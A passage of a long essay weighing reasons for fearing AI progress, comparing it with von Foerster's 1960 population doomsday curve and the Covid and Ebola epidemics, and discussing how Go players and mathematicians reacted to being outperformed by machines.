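Demographers were scornful, and some of the letters that Science printed called the article "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Two years later Harold Dorn wrote in the same journal that the prediction would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable. Critics also pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. The real minimum is longer, because only women of childbearing age can have babies, but even the nine-month limit rules out the end of the curve, since the formula has the population doubling faster than that from about May 2025 on.

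Dorn was wrong about the record. Population stayed close to the curve for three decades and began to fall behind only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). In an October 2026 essay for Science, reported by Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall found that hyperbolic growth did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The formula was therefore the better guide for anyone planning schools or harvests for 1985. The critics were right that the curve had to break, but they could not work out from that when it would.

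Population growth began to slow thirty years before the total fell back to the formula's curve. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* dates the peak growth rate to 1963, at about 2.3% a year. The formula called for only about 1.6% that year, so population was pulling ahead of the curve just as its growth rate began to fall. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

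The doubling times also show the break, but only in hindsight. Population took about 127 years to go from one billion to two, and 47 years to go from two to four. On a hyperbolic curve each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling from four billion to eight should have taken about 24 years, but it took 48.

Population growth slowed because parents had fewer children. The earlier boom came from better food, sanitation and medicine, which kept more children alive, and not from women having many more of them. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that this source of growth runs out because death rates can only fall so far, and that families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. City life, contraception, and women's education and paid work reduced births further. As a result, more people and more wealth no longer led to faster population growth.

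The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, almost exactly the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had asked for. They imagined a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature, and mentioned proposals to tax large families heavily. Most of the fall came from families' own choices. Some governments used force, notably India in its sterilisation campaigns of the 1970s and China in its one-child policy. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without these programmes. If he is right, people suffered a great deal because of a fear that was out of proportion to the evidence.

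Extrapolating the curve backwards should also have made readers cautious. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* notes that the curve puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. Birchenall points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the first age of farming, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found slow exponential growth at first and hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, so the 1960 pattern fits only a few centuries of human history well. His refitted curve reaches infinity in 2030.

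### Machines in place of people

Population is a useful comparison for AI because of the feedback loop behind its growth. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained the loop with two assumptions. The first is that each person has some chance of inventing something that improves technology by a small percentage, so technology improves faster when there are more people. The second is that population rises to whatever number current technology can support. Together they imply that the number of people added each year is proportional to the square of the population, as in the 1960 paper.

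The second assumption comes from Malthus. He thought that extra food would always lead to more people, and as long as it did, every invention eventually led to more inventors. Once richer families started having fewer children, people kept inventing, but their inventions no longer increased the number of inventors. If population stays constant in Kremer's model, technology grows exponentially instead of hyperbolically.

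In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI might restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. Research still makes the world richer, but that wealth no longer produces many more researchers, because people do not have more children when they get richer. If AI systems can do research, money can buy researchers directly. A company could sell a good AI system, spend the proceeds on chips to run thousands of AI researchers, and use their discoveries to build a better system to sell. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, but a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has a computer to run it on.

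Whether AI already speeds up AI research has to be measured. Even if the loop closes completely, growth need not be hyperbolic. Suppose technology doubles, and the extra wealth pays for twice as many AI researchers. If each researcher adds twice as much to technology per year as before, progress is four times as fast and growth is hyperbolic, as in Kremer's model. If each adds the same amount as before, progress is twice as fast and growth is exponential. If each adds half as much, because the easy discoveries are gone, progress is no faster than before and growth is linear. Alexander's argument explains how the loop could start again, but the kind of growth that follows depends on how quickly discoveries get harder.

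Machines also have limits. AI researchers need chips and electricity, and factories and power stations take years to build. Some experiments take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is, which may be the machine equivalent of the nine months of pregnancy. Investors may stop paying if the returns disappoint. Governments or companies could also decide to slow down, which would be a peoplo-stat for computers.

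Population growth slowed because parents who got richer wanted fewer children. AI has no obvious counterpart, since a company that gets richer from AI research usually has reason to buy more of it. This is the best argument for taking Alexander's loop seriously. But the popular argument about population also missed the change in family size, because Ehrlich was looking at food and von Foerster at floor space. Being unable to think of anything that would stop AI's growth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that nothing will, especially for someone who hasn't asked the people who build chips and power stations.

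### The argument from failed prophecies

On 13 November 2026, researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference", according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). Many of them laughed about the old forecast, then discussed superintelligent computers. Their laughter suggests a popular argument against fear of AI, that Malthus, Ehrlich and von Foerster were clever people who all wrongly predicted disaster from a compounding process, so the people now predicting disaster from AI are probably wrong too.

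This argument deserves some weight. The three forecasts show that a good fit to past data, even 2,000 years of it, is not enough to predict where a process will end. Anyone whose fear of AI rests only on a rising curve should therefore be less confident. The three forecasts are weaker evidence against a forecast that also gives a mechanism and checks its limits. World population growth slowed because parents had fewer children, and that decision does not limit how many chips a factory can make or how much a program can learn.

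People who list failed prophecies also tend to choose the entertaining ones. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer led governments to cut pollution, and speakers in Vienna cited both as cases in which alarm helped. A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards, because the disaster doesn't happen in either case. Von Foerster's article in Science is hard to count as a successful warning, since there is little sign that it led couples to have smaller families. Past predictions of human extinction have necessarily all failed, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

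Von Foerster's forecast was conditional, so strictly speaking it was not false. According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has over the last two millennia. Pielke therefore reads the paper as a demonstration that the trend could not continue for another century, and it did not. Many forecasts of runaway AI can be read the same way. They can be correct about what follows from a trend but useless for judging how likely the trend is to last.

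A fear of AI could also be justified even if the curve never comes close to infinity. In von Foerster's story, people are squeezed to death only at densities far beyond those of today's eight billion. Machines that do better research than people might be dangerous after a few more doublings, well before chips or electricity run short. Population growth followed a logistic curve and slowed before overcrowding did that harm, but the same kind of curve would not prevent harm from AI if it levelled off above the point where the harm occurs.

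AI forecasts have an advantage over the one from 1960 because people can check them sooner. Pielke argues that predictions help decision makers most when the predicted events come soon, so that people can compare many forecasts with what happened, as they do with the weather. Von Foerster's date was 66 years away, long enough for the population to double about twice at the 1960 rate. When an AI measure doubles within months, people can check several times a year whether the doubling time is still shrinking, holding steady or getting longer.

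## The epidemic comparison

Cases in an epidemic can double within days, much faster than world population, which took decades. Several writers on AI use early 2020 to explain why they are alarmed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said around New Year 2025 that AI was where Covid-19 had been in late February 2020. August (2025) quotes him in *Something's Coming* and recalls that The New York Times ran one of its first front-page stories about the virus on 22 February, and schools were closing three weeks later.

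Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared AI progress to the Covid-19 epidemic in a widely shared blog post of September 2025, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". In early 2020, case numbers were small but kept doubling, and most politicians and journalists looked at the small numbers instead of the doubling. Schrittwieser thinks commentators repeat this error when they see AI systems make mistakes and conclude that progress has stalled. *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, a podcast episode about the post, gives his forecast that if the length of task AI can complete doubles every three to four months, AI systems will work alone for a full day by 2026 and match experts across many fields by 2027.

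*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* credits a similar argument to the philosopher Will MacAskill. Many of the people who warned of a pandemic while the virus was still in Wuhan relied on the growth trend, while newspapers reassured readers that there were only 300 cases outside China. The essay notes that anything doubling twice a year grows a million-fold in a decade.

The best-known essay, *Something big is happening in AI*, hardly uses this arithmetic. Shumer (2026) thinks AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. In the version that Fortune printed, Shumer, who runs an AI company, gives no growth rate and argues mainly from his own surprise. He describes the app he wants, leaves for four hours, and comes back to a finished product.

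Patel's remark and Shumer's essay both likened the present to late February 2020, though they came more than 13 months apart. That gap is only weak evidence against the comparison, because AI task length doubles much more slowly than coronavirus cases did. US cases were doubling every three days in March 2020, so they went through seven doublings in three weeks. Seven doublings of AI task length would take about two years at Schrittwieser's rate, or four years at the older rate of one every seven months. People therefore have much longer to prepare than they had in 2020.

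### How an epidemic grows and stops

Epidemics grow exponentially because each case causes new ones. Epidemiologists call the average number of new cases per case R. If R is 2.5, one case leads to 2.5 others, those lead to 6.25, and the tenth round adds about 9,500. If each round takes five days, the number of new cases doubles roughly every four days. R stays the same however many people are ill, as long as almost everyone they meet can still catch the disease.

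In the simplest model of an epidemic, people who recover are immune, so each case causes fewer new ones as the virus spreads. Suppose each case causes R = 2.5 new ones when nobody is immune. Once 20% of the population is immune, a fifth of the contacts that would have passed on the virus no longer do, and each case causes only two new ones. At 40% immunity each case causes 1.5, and at 60% it causes 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. Growth stops when the immune share reaches 1 − 1/R.

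Infections don't stop at that point, because many people are still ill and each still infects almost one other person. If nobody changes their behaviour, about 89% of the population will have caught the virus by the end. People can also stop the growth much earlier by avoiding each other. A 60% cut in the contacts that spread the virus lowers R from 2.5 to one, even when nobody is immune.

### Growth bias during the pandemic

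In the second half of March 2020, the psychologists Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three online studies of Americans for their paper *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In one study, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Because the early guesses were too high, the error was not simply a failure to realize that there were many cases.

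In the next study, some participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and stating that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more (p = 0.019). But the control group had not read the doubling time, so the extra support may have come from learning an alarming fact rather than from better reasoning about growth.

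The last study avoids this problem because everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time. They then estimated the number of cases 15 days later, after five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Some gave a single answer, while others worked towards it in steps of three days. Those who worked in steps gave final estimates that were 173% higher and were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). A statistical analysis linked the extra support to the higher estimates. This is good evidence that correcting the bias can change people's opinions about policy, though Lammers and colleagues did not observe whether anyone stayed at home.

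Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the experiment with German students in November 2020. The students' bias was similarly strong, even after eight months of pandemic news. A short explanation again reduced it, and students who received one approved of contact restrictions considerably more.

People's estimates of exponential growth also depend on how the question is asked. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports a study in which 459 Swiss students imagined a country with 974 cases, growing by 26% a day. There would be about a million cases after 30 days, but students who were told the daily growth rate gave a median guess of 15,000. Those who were told instead that cases doubled every three days gave a median of 256,000. Students did much better when asked how long the country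 would take to reach a million cases. Their median answer was the correct 30 days, whether they were given the growth rate or the doubling time.

This result weakens the argument that growth bias makes people too calm about AI. Most public discussion of AI is about dates, such as when a machine will be able to do a lawyer's job, and people seem to handle exponential growth much better when it is put in terms of dates. This may partly explain why the public in Meikle's surveys did not give later dates than the experts, although his participants had no growth rate to work from.

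Pandemic forecasts also show that people can misjudge growth and harm in opposite directions. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople what would happen by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021).

| UK forecast for the end of 2020 | Laypeople, median | Experts, median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 250,000 | 4 million | about 6.4 million |
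| Deaths | 20,000 | 30,000 | 75,346 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 40 | 9.5 | about 11.8 |

Laypeople expected far too few infections and thought each infection was more than three times as deadly as it was. Correcting only their estimate of growth would have left them too frightened. Fear of AI also depends on both how fast people think machines will improve and how much harm they think a more capable machine would do. Better intuition about doubling corrects only the first estimate.

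The essays on AI also make the pandemic sound easier to foresee than it was. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* recalls that on 20 February 2020, a group of forecasters with excellent track records gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. The US stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. Alexander concludes that the pandemic was hard to predict and that the real failure was waiting for proof, when even a 10% chance of catastrophe would have justified preparing. If he is right, the lesson of early 2020 is more about acting under uncertainty than about extending curves.

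### Unit, mechanism and ceiling

Epidemiologists miss many cases in their counts, but there is a true number to find. METR's time horizon is expressed in minutes of human work, yet nobody can count an AI model's time horizon directly. Researchers have to choose a set of tasks and a statistical model, and the result depends on both. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and finds that a different statistical model predicts success on them better than the standard one.

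An epidemic grows because infections cause more infections. AI ability grows for several reasons, including more computing power, better algorithms and new training methods, and some of these could stall while others continue. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes that gains from larger models and more data have already levelled off. On this account, total ability kept rising because developers taught the models to reason, and the apparent exponential is two S-curves, one after the other.

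An epidemic is limited by the number of people who can catch the virus. In *AI Is Not Covid*, a reply to Shumer, Coogan points out that after about a billion reported infections, another tenfold increase was impossible. He thinks AI has much more room to grow, because humanity uses only a tiny fraction of the sun's energy and devotes less than 1% of what it uses to AI. But energy, like computing power, is only an input, so no one can infer from the sun's output how capable a machine can become.

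The 2026 preprint estimates the ceiling by fitting an S-curve to METR's data. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from an American think tank, mocks a University of Pennsylvania preprint that predicted such a plateau, because on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. New models can exceed a predicted ceiling, but that doesn't rule out a higher one. Epidemiologists had similar trouble with Ebola in 2014. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* fitted logistic curves to the outbreak, and the estimated final size for Sierra Leone and Guinea kept rising as new data arrived.

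Critics of Shumer have also objected that AI spreads through society differently from a virus. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, writes that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, whereas markets, regulation and slow purchasing departments all affect AI. Coogan adds that almost anyone could catch the virus, but AI will change a programmer's job long before a surgeon's. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accept that AI now completes complex tasks at record speed but call the essay's tone irresponsible.

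Coogan makes a good point about uneven effects. Pavón's contrast is too sharp, since people slowed Covid by changing their behaviour and governments slowed it by closing schools. Institutions may also delay the use of AI at work without delaying its development. For example, if a hospital takes three years to buy software, a laboratory can still train a better model during that time.

### Growth that someone has to pay for

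A virus keeps spreading if everyone carries on as before, but spending on AI grows only if investors keep deciding to spend more than last year. Suppose AI ability doubles whenever spending on the next model doubles, and spending doubles every year. Ability then grows exponentially, and its graph looks just like an epidemic's. But if investors merely repeat last year's budget, the growth stops at once, even though AI has not reached a technical limit.

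The money required also grows exponentially. A company that spends $1 billion on a model this year and doubles its spending annually will need about $1 trillion in ten years. Growth can reach the limit of what anyone will pay long before an ability reaches its own ceiling. Investors can also change their minds together within weeks, whereas immunity builds up gradually as people are infected.

Better algorithms weaken this objection, since they let developers get more from the same budget. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* estimates that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms have each been growing more than threefold a year. If spending on computing levelled off, algorithms might keep improving, though perhaps more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Growth would look more like the spread of a disease if AI systems earned the money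 for their successors or did the research themselves, as in Alexander's loop. Until AI systems do most of this, the epidemic model describes the shape of the curve better than it explains the cause.

### When a trend is enough

A defender of the comparison can reply that people often extrapolate successfully without knowing the mechanism. Sailors predicted tides from past tides long before Newton explained them. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid, but argues that a trend that has lasted for years makes it unreasonable to be confident that progress will stall. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the trend will continue for another decade.

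The Ebola epidemic shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues used data up to late August 2014 to project that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported ones. The table compares their projections for reported cases with the counts they gave for September and the counts in the CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015).

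| Country | Date in 2014 | Projected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| Sierra Leone | 13 September | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| Liberia | 27 December | 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | 27 December | 7,600 | 9,409 |

Both projections were accurate to within 10% two weeks ahead. Four months ahead, the one for Liberia was 28 times too high and the one for Sierra Leone was too low. Cases in Liberia had been doubling every 15 to 20 days, so the country's December figure was based on six to eight more doublings. Meltzer and colleagues had warned that it might be better not to project more than about three months ahead.

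These projections were inaccurate even though they came from a model that included a mechanism for how the disease spreads. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) explain in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* that Ebola spread mostly within families, and that people changed their behaviour as they learned of the danger. Growth in individual districts fell below exponential after a few rounds of infection. National totals hid this because local outbreaks began at different times. An AI trend that combines many abilities could similarly hide slowing growth in individual abilities.

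The mechanism was still useful because officials could use it to work out what would end the epidemic. In the model, cases fell once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or in other settings where they were less likely to infect anyone. Officials could also estimate the effect of delay. If they began expanding treatment on 23 September, the epidemic peaked at 1,335 new cases a day. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178, and after another month's delay there were 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January. A trend line for AI can support a warning, but it doesn't give governments a comparable target.

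Chowell and colleagues think simple curves that don't model how a disease spreads can be useful early in an outbreak, but they would treat forecasts more than a few weeks ahead as scenarios. For AI, extending a trend is reasonable when the forecast covers only a few doublings and the causes of past growth are still in place. Schrittwieser's forecast for 2026 covered at most five doublings and was easy to check. The forecast of million-fold growth over a decade requires twenty. If the doubling time turned out to be a year instead of six months, growth would be about a thousand-fold, and the forecast would be a thousand times too high.

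### What the comparison adds to the fear

The essays compare AI with COVID-19 in February 2020, an outbreak that readers know became a pandemic. Few people would be as alarmed to hear that AI is where Ebola was in September 2014. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about both outbreaks, and in 2014 she quoted a projection of a million Ebola cases, but the final count was 28,610. Her warning may still have been right, since Chowell and colleagues think the dire early estimates probably helped prompt the strong international response. Public interest also followed the evidence, as Google searches for "Exponential Ebola" rose with the number of cases and dropped quickly after the epidemic peaked.

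A virus is also frightening in ways that compound interest is not, because it is invisible, hard to control and able to copy itself. The comparison may plausibly make AI more frightening by suggesting it shares these qualities, but the pandemic experiments can't show this, since they changed only how people thought about the numbers. In a better test, researchers would give people the same figures for AI growth alongside an epidemic, a savings account or no comparison, and then measure how afraid they were.

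AI progress is partly invisible, as the early spread of an epidemic is, because people who use only free or old systems may not see what the newest ones can do. Shumer thinks this keeps them from preparing, and he wants to warn his friends. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson regretted holding back a similar warning early in the pandemic. In Aaronson (2020), *On "armchair epidemiology"*, he apologises to a friend whose parents had caught Covid, because fear of ridicule had stopped him from warning her properly. Someone who remembers holding back then may speak up sooner about AI, whether or not the evidence is as good.

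The epidemic comparison fits loss of control less well. Shumer writes that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future, and that he has almost no influence over it. An ordinary person may feel as helpless as they would against a virus. But the companies' managers can decide not to train the next model, and nobody has that kind of control over an epidemic.

The idea of self-copying conflates growth in numbers with growth in ability. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* estimates that the number of copies developers can run grows 25-fold a year. That number and the time horizon, which measures ability, could each grow without the other. In an epidemic, the number of infections measures growth, and each infection can cause more, whereas a longer time horizon does not by itself produce a still longer one.

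## Being outperformed by a machine

A program that plays Go or proves theorems can make people feel outclassed in a way that a virus does not, because it does well what some people have spent their lives learning to do. Part of the alarm about AI may therefore be anxiety about being overtaken. Psychologists studied this anxiety in competition between people long before machines became serious competitors.

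### Which rivals hurt most

Leon Festinger (1954), in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes*, argued that people want to know how good they are at things, and compare themselves with others when they have no objective measure. They prefer to compare themselves with people of similar ability, and the urge to compare weakens as the gap widens. In Festinger's example, a beginner at chess doesn't compare himself with the masters.

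Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model (1988) predicts when another person's success will hurt, based on how well that person does, how close they are, and how much the activity matters to one's idea of oneself. Closeness can come from family ties, friendship, or similarity in age, background or work. A violinist can enjoy her brother's win at a chess tournament and tell her friends about it, but losing an orchestra seat to him may hurt more than losing it to a stranger.

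Tesser and Jonathan Smith tested the idea in 1980 with a word-guessing game in which men chose clues for friends and strangers. The men gave friends easier clues than strangers got when the researchers described it as just a game, but harder ones when they described it as a test of important abilities. People can also protect themselves by working harder, keeping their distance from the rival, or deciding that the activity doesn't matter much to them.

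### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

Lee Sedol of South Korea had won 18 international Go titles when he played AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, in March 2016. He had seen the games it won against the European champion, Fan Hui, five months earlier, and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1. After the third game he apologised to the public and said the defeat was his, not humanity's.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) gives Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, for successive versions of DeepMind's Go program.

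| Version | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 online games against professionals, around New Year 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | 5,185 |

The 595-point gap between the first two versions corresponds to odds of about thirty to one in favor of the second. Lee had judged the first version and then had to play the much stronger second one. The gap may have been smaller against a human, because the ratings come largely from games between programs.

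After the match, Lee said he did not necessarily think AlphaGo was better than him. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the Korean professional association over fees, so AlphaGo may not have been the only reason. But in 2024 he again blamed AI, telling The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game.

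Lee's loss of hope followed the evidence. In 2016 he had won a game and could reasonably think that people might catch up, but by 2019 they clearly could not. His loss of hope fits Festinger's theory less well, because the theory predicts that he would stop comparing himself with programs once the gap became enormous, as chess players mostly have. Lee seems to have cared less about beating a particular opponent than about being the best, which he could not be if a program was better by any margin.

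Most other professionals kept playing, and many trained with the programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from seven decades of professional play and found that professionals improved markedly after such programs appeared. They could also still earn a living, since tournaments pay people to play other people.

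### A hundred reactions to 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have less protection, because a proof is just as valid if a machine finds it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had posed. The average solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning with a public model, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026, reprinted from The Economist). At first only 127 of the solved problems came with code that lets a computer check the logic.

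Two days later the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting mathematicians' gut reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Xiaolei Wu looked through the group theory section and found almost all the major open problems in his field. He had expected this to happen, but about a year later. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, "complete science fiction". Nicholas Williams expected mathematicians to need a long time to digest the papers, and thought it sad for people who like solving problems that this skill no longer set them apart.

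Others were grieving. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, cried so hard that he woke his daughter, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). OpenAI had solved every major open problem he had raised in public. Alain Valette, who had worked for 46 years on questions that were now solved, felt stabbed in the back. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture in group theory, compared himself to an archaeologist who is slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton when a company dynamites the site and hands him the bones.

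Some mathematicians were thrilled. Alex Kontorovich wrote that the Riemann result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", and the physicist Isaac Kim listed solved problems in fields "dear to my heart" (Zvi, *New Math from OpenAI*). Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that the release included major advances and that mathematicians would learn a lot from working out how to check them.

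Still others were unimpressed. One topologist called the papers he knew about "gross to look at", and Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that several papers in his area were too vague to count as proofs. OpenAI withdrew three papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague saying that as a journal editor he would have put one of the papers "straight into the bin". Wu noticed some people online still saying that the solved problems in their fields weren't very important.

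The collection can't show how common each feeling was, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write to a blog, and those who weren't troubled mostly left no record. Earlier reporting also found a milder mood. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July and was surprised that many were optimistic about their own work. Abhishek Saha, a professor in London, had compared himself to a conductor who no longer had to play every instrument, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. But the machines had done much more by October, and some of the optimists may have changed their minds.

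Tesser's model explains some of this variation. The people who suffered most in these accounts had usually worked for years on a problem that a machine solved. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared a result on matrix multiplication, which is outside his speciality, to Bob Beamon's record-breaking long jump. Yet he broke down in interviews about what the machines meant for mathematics as a whole. Kim fits Tesser's model less well, since he was apparently awed by results in the fields he cared about most.

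Some of the grief had little to do with being outperformed. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said she was mourning the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on a problem she loved. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that nobody can unhear a spoiler. An anonymous letter containing the same proofs would have hurt Chu in much the same way, though it would have given her no rival to envy.

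### Whether a machine is close enough to be a rival

A car's speed doesn't humiliate a runner. By Tesser's account, a machine should hurt people's pride only if they see it as close to them. A machine has no family, age or career, but AI models that do mathematics resemble mathematicians in what they do. They learn from mathematicians' papers, work on the same problems and write up the results in the same form. Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

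Experiments suggest that robots able to outperform people seem more threatening when they look human. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues showed people a video of either an android that looked very much like a person or a humanoid robot that was roughly human in shape but plainly a machine. They also told some participants that such robots could outperform humans at various physical and mental tasks. Among the participants told this, those who saw the android perceived a greater threat to jobs and safety and to human identity, and supported robotics research less, than those who saw the humanoid robot. Without that information, participants found the two robots about equally threatening.

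Tesser's model would predict this result if human appearance makes a robot seem close. People may also find a capable android eerie, or imagine that it could pass for a person and deceive them, so the result doesn't prove that they saw it as a rival.

In *Can we control it?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed some participants robots that could supposedly ignore human commands and showed others robots that had to obey. Participants who saw the autonomous robots found them more threatening to jobs, safety and human uniqueness, and were more opposed to robotics research. Lack of control is a reason for fear that the rivalry theories leave out. A chess program that beats everyone can hurt people's pride without frightening them, because its owner can shut it down.

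Both experiments measured opinions just after a short video, so they can't show whether the feeling lasts. The robots also had bodies, which language models lack, so the results may not carry over to software that proves theorems.

### Losing a job to a robot

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2019), covers eleven studies and surveys of more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. In one study, 62% of participants preferred that a person rather than a robot take over when other workers lost their jobs, but only 37% preferred a human replacement when they imagined losing their own job. This suggests that the fear of AI is not mainly hurt pride, which should make it especially painful for people to lose their own job to a machine.

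Their explanation fits social comparison. Losing a job to another person suggests that the other person is better. Most people don't think of software as a peer, so losing a job to it threatens their self-worth less. However, robots made people more worried about their economic future. A worker replaced by another person can apply elsewhere, but if a machine can do her work, other employers may not need her either.

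This result is evidence against treating fear of machines as ordinary rivalry, though it fits Tesser's view that losing to a distant rival hurts less. The mathematicians may be an exception because they identify so strongly with their work and because the software worked in their own style. People in the studies mostly imagined losing. Duminil-Copin's shock is better evidence of how a real loss feels, but he is one person, and nobody knows how he would have reacted if a human had solved all his problems overnight.

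A machine can also make work less enjoyable without taking it over. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Suqing Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 3,562 people did everyday tasks such as writing and brainstorming. People did better with AI's help, but when they moved on to a task without it, their motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. So Saha's pleasure in conducting may not last, although a few minutes of office work are a poor guide to how a mathematician feels when working on a problem they love.

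### Moving the line

People can also protect their standing by changing which qualities they consider essential to being human. In *The AI Effect*, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) found that participants who read about advances in AI gave more weight to qualities they thought machines lacked, such as morality and personality, than participants who read about something else. They did not give more weight to abilities that machines shared.

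Several reactions from mathematicians could be examples of this. In September more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter about AI companies, quoted by Mint in *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, which described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Williams wrote that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good. Someone who had always valued proofs above all else might now find these arguments convenient.

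But mathematicians were making these arguments before computers threatened to replace them. The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics. Dafermos's feelings about OpenAI also don't affect whether he was right that some papers were too vague.

Sauer thinks mathematicians' role would shrink if they retreated to whatever seems human at the moment, and he wants them to expand their idea of what a mathematician does. His worry seems justified, because a machine might also learn to pose good conjectures. If mathematicians base their worth on that skill, they may again have to look for one that still seems human.

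### Why speed matters as well as level

People judge a rival partly by whether it is rising or falling. Nathan Pettit and colleagues (2013) call this status momentum in *Rising Stars and Sinking Ships*. In five studies, people gave more status to a person, product or institution that had risen to a given rank than to one that had fallen to it. If two universities are both in tenth place, the one that was twentieth seems better than the one that was first, because people expect each to keep moving in the same direction. Participants also thought a fall had lowered their own status less than it would have lowered someone else's.

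The same reasoning would make a fast-improving machine seem more threatening than its current ability warrants, though Pettit and colleagues studied neither AI nor fear. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said that within this year AI systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. A system stuck at the student level for a decade would have worried him less, and reasonably so. But a rival that improves by the same amount every month also has momentum, so momentum doesn't require exponential growth.

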